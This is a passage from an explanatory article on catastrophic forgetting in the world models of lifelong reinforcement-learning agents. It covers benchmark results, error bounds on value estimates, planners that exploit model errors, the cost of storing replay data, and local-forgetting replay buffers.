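| Model-free | Coreset | 37.31 | 77.97 |
| Model-free | Perfect memory | 41.51 | 77.58 |

The fine-tuned world model reached an average performance of 24.86% across the six tasks. An agent that always succeeded at the sixth task and always failed at the other five would reach 16.67%. If the fine-tuned model solved the sixth task every time, its success rate on the five older tasks averaged about 10%. Its regret was much closer to that of the other model-based agents than its average performance was, so it had learned the tasks reasonably well as they arrived. The learning curves, which combine seven runs with different random seeds, show its success on each old task collapsing as soon as the next one began.

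The perfect-memory agent used the same network and planner and reached 73.09%, so the network was large enough to hold most of what the six tasks required. Its lead of 48 percentage points over the unprotected agent is the best estimate here of what an unprotected model loses. Synaptic intelligence closed about a third of that gap, and the stored sample closed about three quarters. The table gives no error bars, and the 0.16-point difference between the perfect-memory and online agents is too small to rank them. The online agent's lower regret may come from its more frequent updates, since the neural networks were retrained only every 250 steps.

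The model-free results are harder to interpret as forgetting because these agents had trouble learning the tasks in the first place. Fine-tuned SAC averaged 0.69% over six tasks, so its success rate was at most about 4% even on the task it had just finished training on. All five model-free agents had high regret, and keeping all the data brought average performance to only 41.51%.

Liu and colleagues also measured the world models directly. They stored data from each task separately and tracked each model's mean squared error on every task it had seen. The fine-tuning, synaptic intelligence and coreset models had higher errors on old tasks after the agent moved on. The perfect-memory model's errors did not rise, and the online agent's stayed nearly constant. These results agree with the success rates and support the view that the agents failed because their world models forgot. However, Liu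 and colleagues report the errors only as curves, without a table of values. They also do not say that the stored data were held out from training, so the perfect-memory model may have had low errors partly because it was still training on the same transitions.

The benchmark leaves out several problems that a camera-equipped robot would face. Its input is 26 numbers, so there is no image encoder to drift, and the reward function is supplied, so rewards can't be forgotten. Success is also all or nothing, so an agent that took longer to open the door would score the same as long as it finished within 500 steps.

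### When a benchmark contains conflicting physics

In Continual World, the door handle and the drawer handle share the same input slots. Liu and colleagues built Continual Bench partly because of this conflict. A standard forgetting score would count any error the conflict caused as forgetting.

Training one model on data from all the tasks at once can show whether errors come from forgetting or from conflicting data. If this model predicts both handles well, a model that was trained on them in sequence and fails has forgotten something. If the jointly trained model also fails, the inputs do not contain enough information to tell the tasks apart. In Continual Bench, the perfect-memory agent provides this check, and its score of 73.09% shows that a single model can do most of what the benchmark requires.

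The criticism applies to Continual World's list of positions, not to doors and drawers themselves, since a camera image would show which of the two the robot was facing. The original Continual World results also remain valid, because those model-free agents had task labels.

Liu and colleagues also object to other common tests. They argue that Atari games share too little to reveal much about transfer between tasks, and that benchmarks that vary physical properties such as an object's density are unrealistic because real physics does not change. The second objection is less convincing, because the motion a robot's model has to predict changes when the robot puts down an empty mug and picks up a full one, even though the laws of physics stay the same.

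### Losses in other experiments

Large losses also appear in world models that learn from images. Nijjer trained a Dreamer agent on two small grid-world tasks in sequence, without replaying data from the first. Its score on the first task fell from 0.96 to 0, 0.27 and 0.12 in three runs.

In the robot-arm benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, where a score of 100 matches a scripted expert, TD-MPC2's average forgetting was 32.15 when only the actions changed, 57.81 when the objects' appearance changed and 68.68 when both changed. These figures and DreamerV3's lower ones understate how much an unprotected model loses, because they combine results from plain fine-tuning and three protective methods. Models trained with plain fine-tuning forgot the most, about twice as much as models trained with a small share of old data replayed.

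Task order can affect forgetting as much as the choice of agent. When Alyahya and colleagues reversed their sequence of Atari games, DreamerV3's median forgetting fell from 2.263 to 0.893. A single forgetting score therefore describes an agent on one particular sequence and isn't a fixed property of the agent.

### Do more different tasks cause more forgetting?

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023), a master's thesis that appeared online in August 2026, tested whether agents forget more when the new task is less like the old one. The agents learned routes through networks of connected points. Each agent trained for 2,500 episodes on one network and another 2,500 on an altered version, then returned to the first. Graham measured forgetting as the change in the number of steps the agent needed to reach the goal, and ran 100 trials at each of three levels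 of complexity.

The thesis found no statistically significant independent effect of task similarity on forgetting. Results varied widely, with some agents' routes changing by thousands of steps. On the two simpler sets of networks, average forgetting was highest for the most similar tasks, fell by about half as the tasks became less alike, and then rose again. The most complex set showed no such pattern. Graham suggests that similarity and complexity interact, but some ranges of similarity had too few examples to determine whether they do.

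The measure also adds noise. It takes the absolute value of the change in steps, so an agent that found a shorter route would count as having forgotten. The agents chose their actions partly at random during the tests, so the number of steps could change even if their memory did not.

The thesis has little bearing on learned dynamics models. Graham's agents used Q-learning, a model-free method, and stored the value of each action in a table. They had no neural network and did not predict next states. An old value changes only when the agent updates that same table entry while learning routes in the new network, where the best route may be different. This overwriting resembles the conflict between the door and the drawer more than interference between different inputs.

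In neural networks, by contrast, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) and *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021), both cited by Graham, found the most forgetting when tasks were moderately similar. The interference formula, which multiplies gradient overlap by the error on the new data, may explain this. Nearly identical tasks have a large overlap but a small error, say 0.9 and 0.1, for a product of 0.09. Tasks with almost nothing in common might have the reverse, with the same product. For moderately similar tasks, overlap and error might both be 0.5, for a product of 0.25.

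The experiments on world models mostly show more forgetting when tasks differ more, as in the robot-arm results of Zhou and colleagues. Alyahya and colleagues found that DreamerV3 forgot less on six variants of a single game, CoinRun, than on six unrelated Atari games. Its median forgetting scores in the two task orders were 0.416 and 0.340 on CoinRun, compared with 2.263 and 0.893 on Atari. Part of that gap may be because DreamerV3 scored very high on some Atari games, so its performance could fall further. Neither experiment varied similarity along a continuous scale, so forgetting could peak at intermediate similarity in world models too.

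## What does a forgetful model do to an agent's decisions?

Forgetting does harm when it changes which action the agent takes. Suppose the household robot returns to the kitchen and its planner compares two plans for a mug. Opening the dishwasher first would bring a return of 0.86, and pushing the mug straight at the closed door would bring 0. If the model's predictions have drifted and the plans now score 0.6 and 0.3, the robot still opens the door. But if the model no longer predicts that a closed door stops the arm, the second plan looks like a shorter route and scores 0.88, so the robot pushes the mug into the door.

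*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this difference to define an exploitable model as one that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the policies can vary continuously, even if the agent considers only near-optimal policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value. The proof does not show that the reversals are large, or that an agent will encounter them.

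### How wrong can the value estimates be?

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the damage. Let $e$ be the *total variation* error of one prediction, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Run the same policy in the model and in the environment from the same starting state. After one step, the two distributions over states differ by at most $e$. Each further step adds at most another $e$, so after $t$ steps they differ by at most $te$, as a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) also states. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step $t$ differ by at most $te$ too. Discounting and adding them up gives

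$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, t\,e \;=\; \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's true value and $\hat V$ is its value in the model. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 90 times $e$. If forgetting raises the one-step error from 0.01 to 0.1, the limit rises from 0.9 to 9. The highest possible value is 10, so at that point the estimate could be almost anything.

Errors in predicted rewards matter less in the worst case because they do not carry over into later states. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) starts from a version of the lemma in which a reward error of 0.1 adds only 1 to the limit.

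The limit is loose partly because of how it counts. With $e$ at 0.1, the term $te$ passes 1 after ten steps, although two distributions can never differ by more than 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. With correct rewards, this gives

$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

The two limits fall from 0.9 and 9 to 0.83 and 4.74. No general limit can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a case where the error equals the limit. In that case, an agent collects a reward of 1 at every step, but its model predicts a chance $e$ per step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. When $e$ is 0.1, the true value is 10 and the model's estimate is 5.26, a difference of 4.74.

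These figures apply to one fixed policy. An agent that chooses the policy that looks best in its model can do worse than the actual best policy by up to twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

The same calculation limits how far ahead an agent can safely plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the longest effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, at which no policy can beat another by more than a chosen margin in the model but lose to it by more than that margin in the environment. For a margin of 1, that horizon is 11 steps when the error is 0.01 and 4.2 steps when it is 0.1. An agent with γ at 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10 steps, so forgetting that raised the error from 0.01 to 0.1 would take it from just within the limit to more than twice the limit.

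### Only some errors count

All these limits use the model's largest error anywhere, but a forgetful model may be accurate in the living room and useless in the kitchen. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states and actions a policy reaches inside the model. Errors about the kitchen then don't affect the estimated value of a policy for arranging living room cushions, as long as the policy's imagined rollouts never enter the kitchen.

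An agent with one job can benefit from a world model that focuses on its current policy. *Live in the Moment* (2022) describes a version of MBPO that adapts its model this way. On three simulated robots, it predicted the current policy's outcomes much more accurately than ordinary MBPO did, and the paper credits this accuracy with improving performance. A lifelong agent that did the same would give up accuracy it may need later. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound with a separate term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. After a month of arranging cushions, that term would be large for the robot's old mug routine.

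### Errors can grow along a rollout

In an imagined rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Suppose every prediction adds an error of up to $\epsilon$, and the model multiplies any existing error by up to $L$. After $H$ steps the total error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})$$

If a robot's model misplaces a mug by 1 millimetre per step, the error after 15 steps can reach 72 millimetres when $L$ is 1.2, but only 4.8 millimetres when $L$ is 0.8. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate version of the same rule and notes that many practical methods use short rollouts for this reason.

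Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how often prediction errors compound. They trained networks on simulated systems with three state variables and varied how stable the systems were. In stable systems the error soon levelled off, but it grew rapidly as the systems approached instability. Across their experiments, the system affected long-range error more than the model's design did. A robot that slides a mug along a counter may therefore be less affected by a forgetful model than one that balances a tray.

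Lambert and colleagues did not study forgetting, so any claim about how it affects compounding error is an inference. New training can clearly raise the one-step error $\epsilon$. It could also raise $L$ by making the model respond too strongly to small differences in its input, and a test of single predictions would not detect that.

### Planners pick plans that the model overestimates

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, of which 99 would return 5 and one would return 6. If the errors in the predicted returns are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction among the 99 is about 5.25, and the planner almost always chooses the better plan. If forgetting raises the standard deviation to 1, the highest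 prediction among the 99 is about 7.5. The planner then usually chooses one of the worse plans, and the agent gets 5 when its model predicted about 7.5. The planner in Continual Bench scores 150 action sequences in each of three rounds before every movement, which gives it many chances to choose a sequence that the model overestimates.

*SAFER* (2026), a paper on automated driving, notes that agents with trained actors have the same weakness, because they too optimise against the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts Ha and Schmidhuber's warning, from their early work on world models, that an agent trained inside a model of the game Doom could find a policy that scored well there but failed in the real game, usually by reaching states unlike the training data. They made the model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on a particular flaw. In *Recurrent World Models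 Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the resulting agent survived for an average of 918 time steps in the model and 1,092 in the actual game, which shows that an imperfect model can still train a good agent.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured the gap between predicted and received returns for several planners. Predicted returns were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. Most of this gap may come from the agents' value estimate, which was optimistic by design, rather than from planners exploiting the model. The paper found no evidence that a planner using gradients exploited the model more than one using random sampling.

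*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) shows exploitation more clearly, though it studied learned rewards rather than learned dynamics. Searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task when the planner used a learned reward, whereas with the true reward it maintained or improved the return on all but one. The usual accuracy checks did not reveal this problem. One reward model scored 0.88 on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's 256 proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards. If learned dynamics behave similarly, low error on recorded kitchen transitions would not show that a robot can still plan there. A better test would use the action sequences that its planner considers.

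None of these experiments varied forgetting. Continual Bench comes closest, because its drop in success on old tasks came from the world model. Its results do not show how much of the drop came from compounding errors and how much from the planner choosing overestimated plans.

A poor plan can come from a poor search as well as a poor model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) separates these causes by running different planners on the same model with the same computing budget. If a robot fails 60% of the time with its usual planner and 35% with another, the usual planner's search accounts for at least 25 percentage points of the failure rate. This check would be useful in studies of forgetting, because new training could make good plans harder to find even if the model retains its knowledge.

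Overestimates should also be corrected sooner than underestimates, although this too is an inference. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that it can reach through a closed door, the robot will try, and the failure will give it new training data. If the model wrongly predicts that the door is stuck, the planner will avoid it, and the robot may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

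### An actor can learn from false rollouts

In a Dreamer agent, the world model's wrong predictions can have a lasting effect because training on them changes the actor's weights. If the model predicts a reward for pushing a mug at a closed door, training makes the actor more likely to do it. Correcting the model does not undo this until the actor has trained on the corrected rollouts.

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) measured how much bad rollouts can lower a policy's success rate. They replayed demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks inside A2World, a pretrained world model that had not been trained on those tasks. They then trained policies to copy either the original demonstrations or the imagined replays. Policies that copied the originals succeeded 74.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% for those that copied the replays. On tasks that A2World had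 been trained on, the two success rates were within a few percentage points of each other.

This is only an analogy to forgetting, because A2World had never learned the new tasks, whereas a forgetful model may retain part of what it knew. On the other hand, these policies only copied demonstrated actions. An actor that searches for reward inside the model might do worse, because it could also exploit the model's errors.

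The damage also depends on where the rollouts begin. If the replay buffer has discarded its kitchen data, the actor no longer practises in the kitchen and learns few false lessons about it. The actor is more likely to learn false lessons if the buffer still holds some kitchen states but the model no longer predicts accurately what follows from them.

### Forgetting can distort exploration

Many agents receive an extra reward, or *exploration bonus*, for visiting unfamiliar places. Plan2Explore, a method that works with Dreamer, trains several small networks to predict the next latent state and uses their disagreement as the bonus. This could lead a lifelong agent back to places its model has forgotten. For example, if five networks that once agreed about a cupboard now disagree, the robot gets a larger bonus for returning to it. But the networks all train on the same new data, so they may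 drift in the same direction and agree on a wrong prediction, and the bonus would then stay low in the places the robot most needs to relearn.

No one has directly measured disagreement in forgotten regions, but *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured a related bonus based on prediction error. Its agent wandered at random through a 10-by-10 grid, starting from the centre and never returning to it during an episode. When the agent wandered for a million steps without a reset, the bonus at the centre rose because the network forgot that location, but when a reset returned the agent there every 200 steps, the bonus kept falling.

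That kind of bonus does flag forgotten places, but the agent may keep exploring the same ones. To measure the effect, Hwang and colleagues used a simpler bonus based on how often the agent had visited each place, and imitated forgetting by shrinking the counts. When the counts didn't shrink, the agent reached a return of 0.6 in a maze of connected rooms. When every count shrank by 0.1% per iteration, which halves it in about 700 iterations, the return fell to almost 0. A perfect memory has a drawback too. As *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out, bonuses that fade with familiarity give an agent no reason to check whether an old place has changed.

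Disagreement bonuses have had mixed results in lifelong learning experiments. Kessler and colleagues added Plan2Explore, which uses such a bonus, to DreamerV2 on eight tasks from MiniHack, a set of dungeon games. Average performance rose from 0.09 to 0.28, and forgetting fell from 0.37 to 0.13. On three simpler grid-world tasks, average performance was 0.72 without Plan2Explore and 0.46 with it, although the two agents' settings also differed in other ways. The bonus may have reduced forgetting on MiniHack by making the training data more varied. It could not have led the agents to revisit earlier tasks, because they trained in one task's environment at a time.

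### What a retained model is worth

A world model is useful to a lifelong agent mainly because a planner can reuse it when only the reward changes. An actor or critic has to learn again, because the best action and the expected return both depend on the reward. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the dynamics as the part of an agent that all its tasks can share. If the model forgets, the agent loses a skill and a head start on every later task that involves the same objects.

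This works only if the agent can separate the dynamics from the reward. Kessler and colleagues trained DreamerV2 with Plan2Explore for a million steps in a four-room grid, then moved the goal and trained it for another million. Nothing else changed, so a model of the dynamics should have transferred completely. But in all runs except one, the agent solved only one of the two tasks. In the remaining run, it switched between solving and failing each task. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to interference from stored experience with the old goal. The agent had to learn its rewards from data that contained two different rewards for the same location, whereas the planner in Continual Bench received the correct reward function directly.

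### Do lifelong agents need a model that keeps learning?

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) proposes an agent with four learned parts: perception, policies, value functions and a model of how the world changes. All four keep learning throughout the agent's life, with no separate training period. Sutton's later OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", extends this design. The agent sets itself subtasks, learns a skill for each one, learns a model of what each skill does, and plans with those models. If such a model forgets, the agent can still have the skill but no longer predict its effects well enough to decide when to use it.

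The argument for this approach is that the world is far larger than any agent. No training set can cover every kitchen, and kitchens change, so an agent has to keep correcting its model wherever it is working. Liu and colleagues take a similar position and use a model that updates after every step. Richens and colleagues, whom *TTSE* (2026) cites, partly support this argument with a proof that an agent able to generalise to goals requiring many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof does not show that the model must keep learning after the agent starts work.

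Other researchers rely on large-scale pretraining. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from a fixed dataset, and Tharwat and colleagues freeze a pretrained world model, A2World, so that it cannot forget. But on tasks that were not in its training data, A2World's predictions were too inaccurate to learn from, so the robot had to learn directly in the environment, which was a simulator. A frozen model is enough if pretraining covered what the agent will encounter, and researchers disagree mainly about how often that will be true.

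A third group of designs keeps training the model but uses stored data to preserve what it has learned. Nijjer describes a Dreamer-style agent that never clears its replay buffer as the field's "current working answer". In Continual Bench, keeping all past data preserved performance on old tasks about as well as the online method of Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues object that retraining on all that data takes more computation the longer the agent runs.

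## Why can a lifelong agent not simply keep all its experience?

If a world model forgets the kitchen because its training data no longer includes the kitchen, the obvious remedy is to keep every recording and continue training on all of them. On Continual Bench, this worked about as well as anything else Liu and colleagues tried. In *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed a method for agents that keep no old data, but they accept that multitask training could solve the problem for an agent that still had all its data. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that methods which store only some old examples still do worse than training on the full dataset.

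### What a year of video costs

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size Dreamer agents often use, takes 12,288 bytes uncompressed. A robot that records ten such images a second, day and night, collects about 315 million a year, or 3.9 terabytes. DreamerV3's default buffer of 5 million steps would hold less than six days of these images.

A realistic robot camera recording 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames a second produces about 5.9 petabytes of uncompressed colour video a year, 1,500 times as much. Compressing the video to 5 megabits per second reduces this to about 20 terabytes, with some loss of detail.

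Even 20 terabytes is affordable to store. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 cloud prices of less than $25 a month to store a terabyte and more than $30 an hour to rent a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. At those prices, storing the year of small images for a month costs about as much as three hours on that machine.

*Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (Prabhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case with a collection of 39 million photographs. Storing the collection would have cost $350 million in 1987 and cost $83 in 2017, whereas training a standard replay method on it cost over $2,000. *Continual Learning* (2023) argues that the two usual reasons for storing little, memory costs and privacy, are often irrelevant in practice. In the applications it reviews, computation is often the tighter limit.

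### Training time runs out before disk space

A stored recording helps a network only if there is time to train on it. Suppose the robot can replay 32 stored steps for every new one, the ratio DreamerV3 used in Minecraft, and draws them uniformly from its whole history. After a year, the latest day makes up 1/365 of that history. A DreamerV3 batch has 16 sequences, so on average only one batch in 23 would include a sequence from that day.

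Uniform sampling also favours old experience over the robot's lifetime. If the agent replays $k$ steps for every new one, a step recorded at time $s$ has by time $T$ had an expected

$$k\ln(T/s)$$

replays. With $k$ at 32, a step from the end of the first month gets about 80 replays by the end of the year, and a step from the end of the eleventh month gets fewer than three.

The robot could reserve half of every batch for the latest day, but the other half would have to cover a growing number of earlier days.

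| Sampling rule | Quantity | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the whole history | Latest day's share of each batch | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| Half of each batch from the latest day | Average wait between replays of an old step | 23 days | 228 days |
| Half from the latest day in year 1, then the same wait kept at 23 days | Replayed steps needed per new step | 32 | 176 |

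The last rule keeps the agent from neglecting new experience or revisiting old experience less often, but the agent needs more computation each day than the day before. Over a long life, its total computation grows roughly with the square of its age.

These figures overstate the problem if most of the recordings are redundant. The robot does not need to revisit every image of the same closed dishwasher, because training on one refreshes its predictions about the others. How much it must revisit depends on how many different situations the history contains. But if a few recordings can stand in for the rest, there is less reason to keep everything.

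Prabhu and colleagues compared several methods for labelling photographs as they arrived. Every method could use all past images, but its computation was limited to the equivalent of one training update of a simple replay method. Their own method passed each photograph through a pretrained network that was never updated, stored the resulting features, and labelled new photographs by a vote among the most similar stored ones. They report that it beat existing methods by more than 20% in accuracy on two large datasets. Looking up a stored example takes much less computation than training on it, and lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. A world model could use stored transitions in a similar way, but it would need a fixed encoder that suited rooms the robot had not yet seen.

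More stored data can also slow new learning. Cho and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten sets of classes in turn and varied how many old examples they kept. Common benchmarks keep 20 examples per class, about 4% of the data. With larger stores, forgetting fell substantially, and plain replay outperformed more elaborate methods while using much less computation. But training time grew in proportion to the store, and accuracy on new classes fell. Cho and colleagues suggest that old data comes to dominate the training mixture. The network already fits that data, so training on the mixture changes its weights very little.

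Resetting the network's weights before each new set of classes and training on all the data brought the training loss much lower. The mixture of old and new data was the same, so the new data's smaller share cannot be the whole explanation. The old weights themselves must have made learning harder, as in the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues studied.

Kessler and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave a world-model agent, DreamerV2 with Plan2Explore, larger buffers on eight MiniHack tasks. As the buffer grew, forgetting fell and average performance rose, but forward transfer declined, and the agent stopped learning the tasks that needed the most exploration. On Continual Bench, however, the agent that kept everything learned new tasks about as well as the one that kept 10,000 observations. The benchmark's six tasks may have been too few and too short for the old data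 to crowd out the new.

### Recordings the agent may not keep

Sun and colleagues give three reasons why some agents cannot keep all their data: robots have limited storage, privacy rules may forbid a healthcare or service robot to archive what it records, and many devices run pretrained models whose original training data is proprietary or sensitive. They offer these reasons as motivation and do not test how often each applies.

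The privacy argument is stronger for robots than *Continual Learning* allows for machine learning in general. A company that trains on its own product photographs may have no privacy problem, but a household robot records whoever is in the kitchen, and it would take those recordings with it if it moved to a new household. Deleting the recordings may not be enough, because a Dreamer model's image decoder might still reproduce parts of the kitchen.

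*Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) accounts for limited hardware in its definition of continual learning, which requires memory and computation to stay bounded at every step. An agent that stores everything and retrains on it violates both conditions. A home robot could avoid the limits of its own hardware by sending its video to a data centre, but more private data would then leave the home.

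An agent may also lack its original training data, a problem that more storage cannot solve. A laboratory that downloads a pretrained world model usually gets the weights but not the recordings used to train it. If the laboratory then trains the model on data from its own robot, it has no original examples to replay.

Sun and colleagues point out that storing a network usually takes much less space than storing all the transitions it learned from. A model with 200 million weights, at four bytes each, takes 0.8 gigabytes, about a five-thousandth of the space needed for the robot's year of small images. The model also stays the same size as the robot gathers more experience, which raises the question of how much it can retain.

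### A world larger than the agent

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed set out the *big world hypothesis* in 2024. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's notice of an earlier talk by Javed (Amii, 2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy or value function even with infinite data. If that is true, the robot could have every recording on disk and still need to forget because it lacks the capacity to fit them all.

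An agent in this position may do better by *tracking*, which means fitting its current surroundings and changing as they change. Suppose a model has only one adjustable number, and the right value is 0 in the kitchen and 2 in the living room. Training equally on both rooms gives 1, with a squared error of 1 in either room. A model that trains only on recent data might have an error of 4 on its first day in a room and 0 after that. Its average error is 0.13 if the robot stays in each room for 30 days at a time, but 2 if the robot changes rooms every two days. In this example, forgetting the other room gives a lower average error than training equally on both when each stay is longer than four days.

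*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes the design problem similarly. A small agent cannot store all the information the world offers, so how well it performs depends on which information it takes in, keeps and discards.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that making an agent bigger cannot solve the problem of limited capacity, because the agent is part of its environment. They model the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed local rules. An agent in this grid would occupy a finite number of cells, so the environment would have more capacity than the agent, whatever the agent's size.

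Lewandowski and colleagues also show that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal, but this result depends on the goal they give it. That goal, *interactivity*, measures how far an agent can keep making its behaviour more complex while still predicting it from past experience. In their experiments, they estimate it by how much continued learning lowers the agent's prediction error, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that stops therefore scores zero almost by definition. A robot that only has to load one dishwasher has a different goal, and it might reach a good policy and stop learning.

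Whether a lifelong agent faces a big world in this sense depends on its job. Most current tests of world models do not present one. In Continual Bench, for example, the network had enough capacity for most of what the six tasks required, so much of the forgetting was avoidable. A robot that works in hundreds of homes might not be able to avoid it.

### When old experience is wrong

So far the old recordings have been accurate, and the difficulty has been in using them. They can also become false. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 4 for putting a mug in the dishwasher and 2 for putting it in the sink. Then its owner lowers the dishwasher reward to 1. If a fraction $p$ of the dishwasher data comes from after the change, a model that minimises squared error on all of it will predict

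$$4(1-p)+1p = 4-3p$$

The prediction drops below 2 only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. With 90 days of old dishwasher data, the robot would need more than 180 days of new data, collected at the same rate, before it preferred the sink.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with the same rewards. It used an improved version of the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup from 2020, with two goals. In the first phase, the agent trains everywhere, and the reward is 4 at one goal and 2 at the other. In the second phase, the reward of 4 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that goal, which the agent cannot leave. The test then starts the agent at points across the whole environment. To do well, the agent has to learn the new reward, remember the other goal that it no longer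 sees, and change its route from places it has not recently visited.

Wan and colleagues ran the test on DreamerV2 and PlaNet, which controlled a simulated two-part arm from camera images. They tried both keeping all the old data and clearing the buffer when the reward changed, then refilling it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. Both agents failed under either approach. DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at the changed goal when the old data stayed in the buffer. Clearing the buffer let the model learn the new reward correctly, but it became completely wrong about the rest of the environment.

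They also tried a simpler agent on a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They varied the size of the agent's buffer, and in some runs they drew half of each batch from transitions that had brought a reward. The agent didn't adapt properly with any of these settings.

Old data can mislead a model even if neither the physics nor the rewards change. In a small grid world, Wan and colleagues compared models that predicted one step ahead with a model that predicted two. Where the agent ends up after two steps depends on its second action, so the two-step model's predictions reflected the old policy, and its agent failed to adapt. An agent with a one-step model adapted when planning updated states across the grid, but not when planning updated only its current state, so failure to adapt does not always mean the world model is poor.

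Conflicting rewards also caused the interference that Kessler and colleagues saw when they moved the goal in their four-room grid. They list this as a limitation of their method, which keeps experience from every task in the buffer, including the old rewards. Their main experiments avoided the problem because each task had its own set of states, so an old recording could not contradict a new one.

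Wan and colleagues score their agent only on the current rewards, so it should discard the old ones. Kessler and colleagues score theirs on both goal locations, so discarding the old reward would count as forgetting. But their agent sees only a small part of the grid at a time and gets no task label, so at the start of an episode it may have no way to know which goal is active. A good policy would then have to check both locations.

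### A buffer that forgets locally

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to discard false data without losing the rest. A standard buffer removes its oldest item, wherever that item came from. The local-forgetting buffer, LoFo, removes the oldest item from near the place the agent has just visited. For example, new dishwasher data replaces old dishwasher data and leaves recordings of the sink in the buffer.

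The buffer needs a way to measure how close two states are. At the start of training, the agent moves at random, and a small network learns to give similar codes to states one action apart and different codes to states further apart. The network's weights then stay fixed. When a new transition arrives, the buffer compares its code with every stored code and finds the transitions within a set distance. If there are already too many, it deletes the oldest of them before adding the new one.

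In the car task, the simpler agent adapted when it used LoFo, which stored about 30,000 transitions. It failed to adapt even with the best standard buffer, which held all 4.5 million. The result was similar in a small grid world, where LoFo stored about 25,600 transitions and the standard buffers stored up to 1.8 million. With the two largest standard buffers, the grid-world agent reached nearly optimal performance after the change and then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of old transitions. One of these two buffers kept every transition, so removal cannot explain the decline in its case. However, old transitions would have made up a shrinking share of its batches, which could have had a similar effect.

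DreamerV2 and PlaNet train on sequences, so deleting single transitions would leave gaps. The buffer instead keeps the sequence and erases only the outdated reward, so the agent can still train on the images and movements. This suits changes like the one in the dishwasher example, where the reward is different but the door still opens the same way.

Both agents then adapted. At the changed goal, where the correct reward was 1, DreamerV2 with LoFo predicted about 1. With a large standard buffer, it predicted about 2.5, the value an equal mix of old and new rewards would give. With a small standard buffer, it also predicted about 1 but forgot the other goal.

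The method assumes that newer data from the same place is more accurate than older data. This holds for a lasting change to the reward, the only kind of change the experiments included. It would fail if two owners with different preferences used the robot on alternate days, because each owner's data would replace the other's. A weakened motor would make old recordings wrong in every room, but the buffer would replace them only where the robot went. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues add that changed dynamics can alter which states are near each other, so the frozen distance measure would also need updating. Comparing each new transition with the whole buffer takes longer as the buffer grows.

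These results are from older agents and do not show how DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4 would perform on the same tests. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) later added a version of the test with random rewards and another in which the dynamics change as well. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* also addresses changes in dynamics. Alyahya and colleagues train an agent on a sequence of different games. They describe local forgetting as complementary to their method because local forgetting handles a reward change within one task.

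### Which losses are errors?

Forgetting a prediction is an error if it would still be correct when the robot next needs it. A single change can make some predictions obsolete and leave others valid.

| What happens | Old predictions to keep | Old predictions to replace |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves to the living room, and the kitchen stays the same | All those about the kitchen | None |
| The owner permanently lowers the dishwasher reward | How the door, rack and mugs move | The old dishwasher reward |
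| A motor weakens for good | Where the walls and cupboards are | How far the arm moves on each command |
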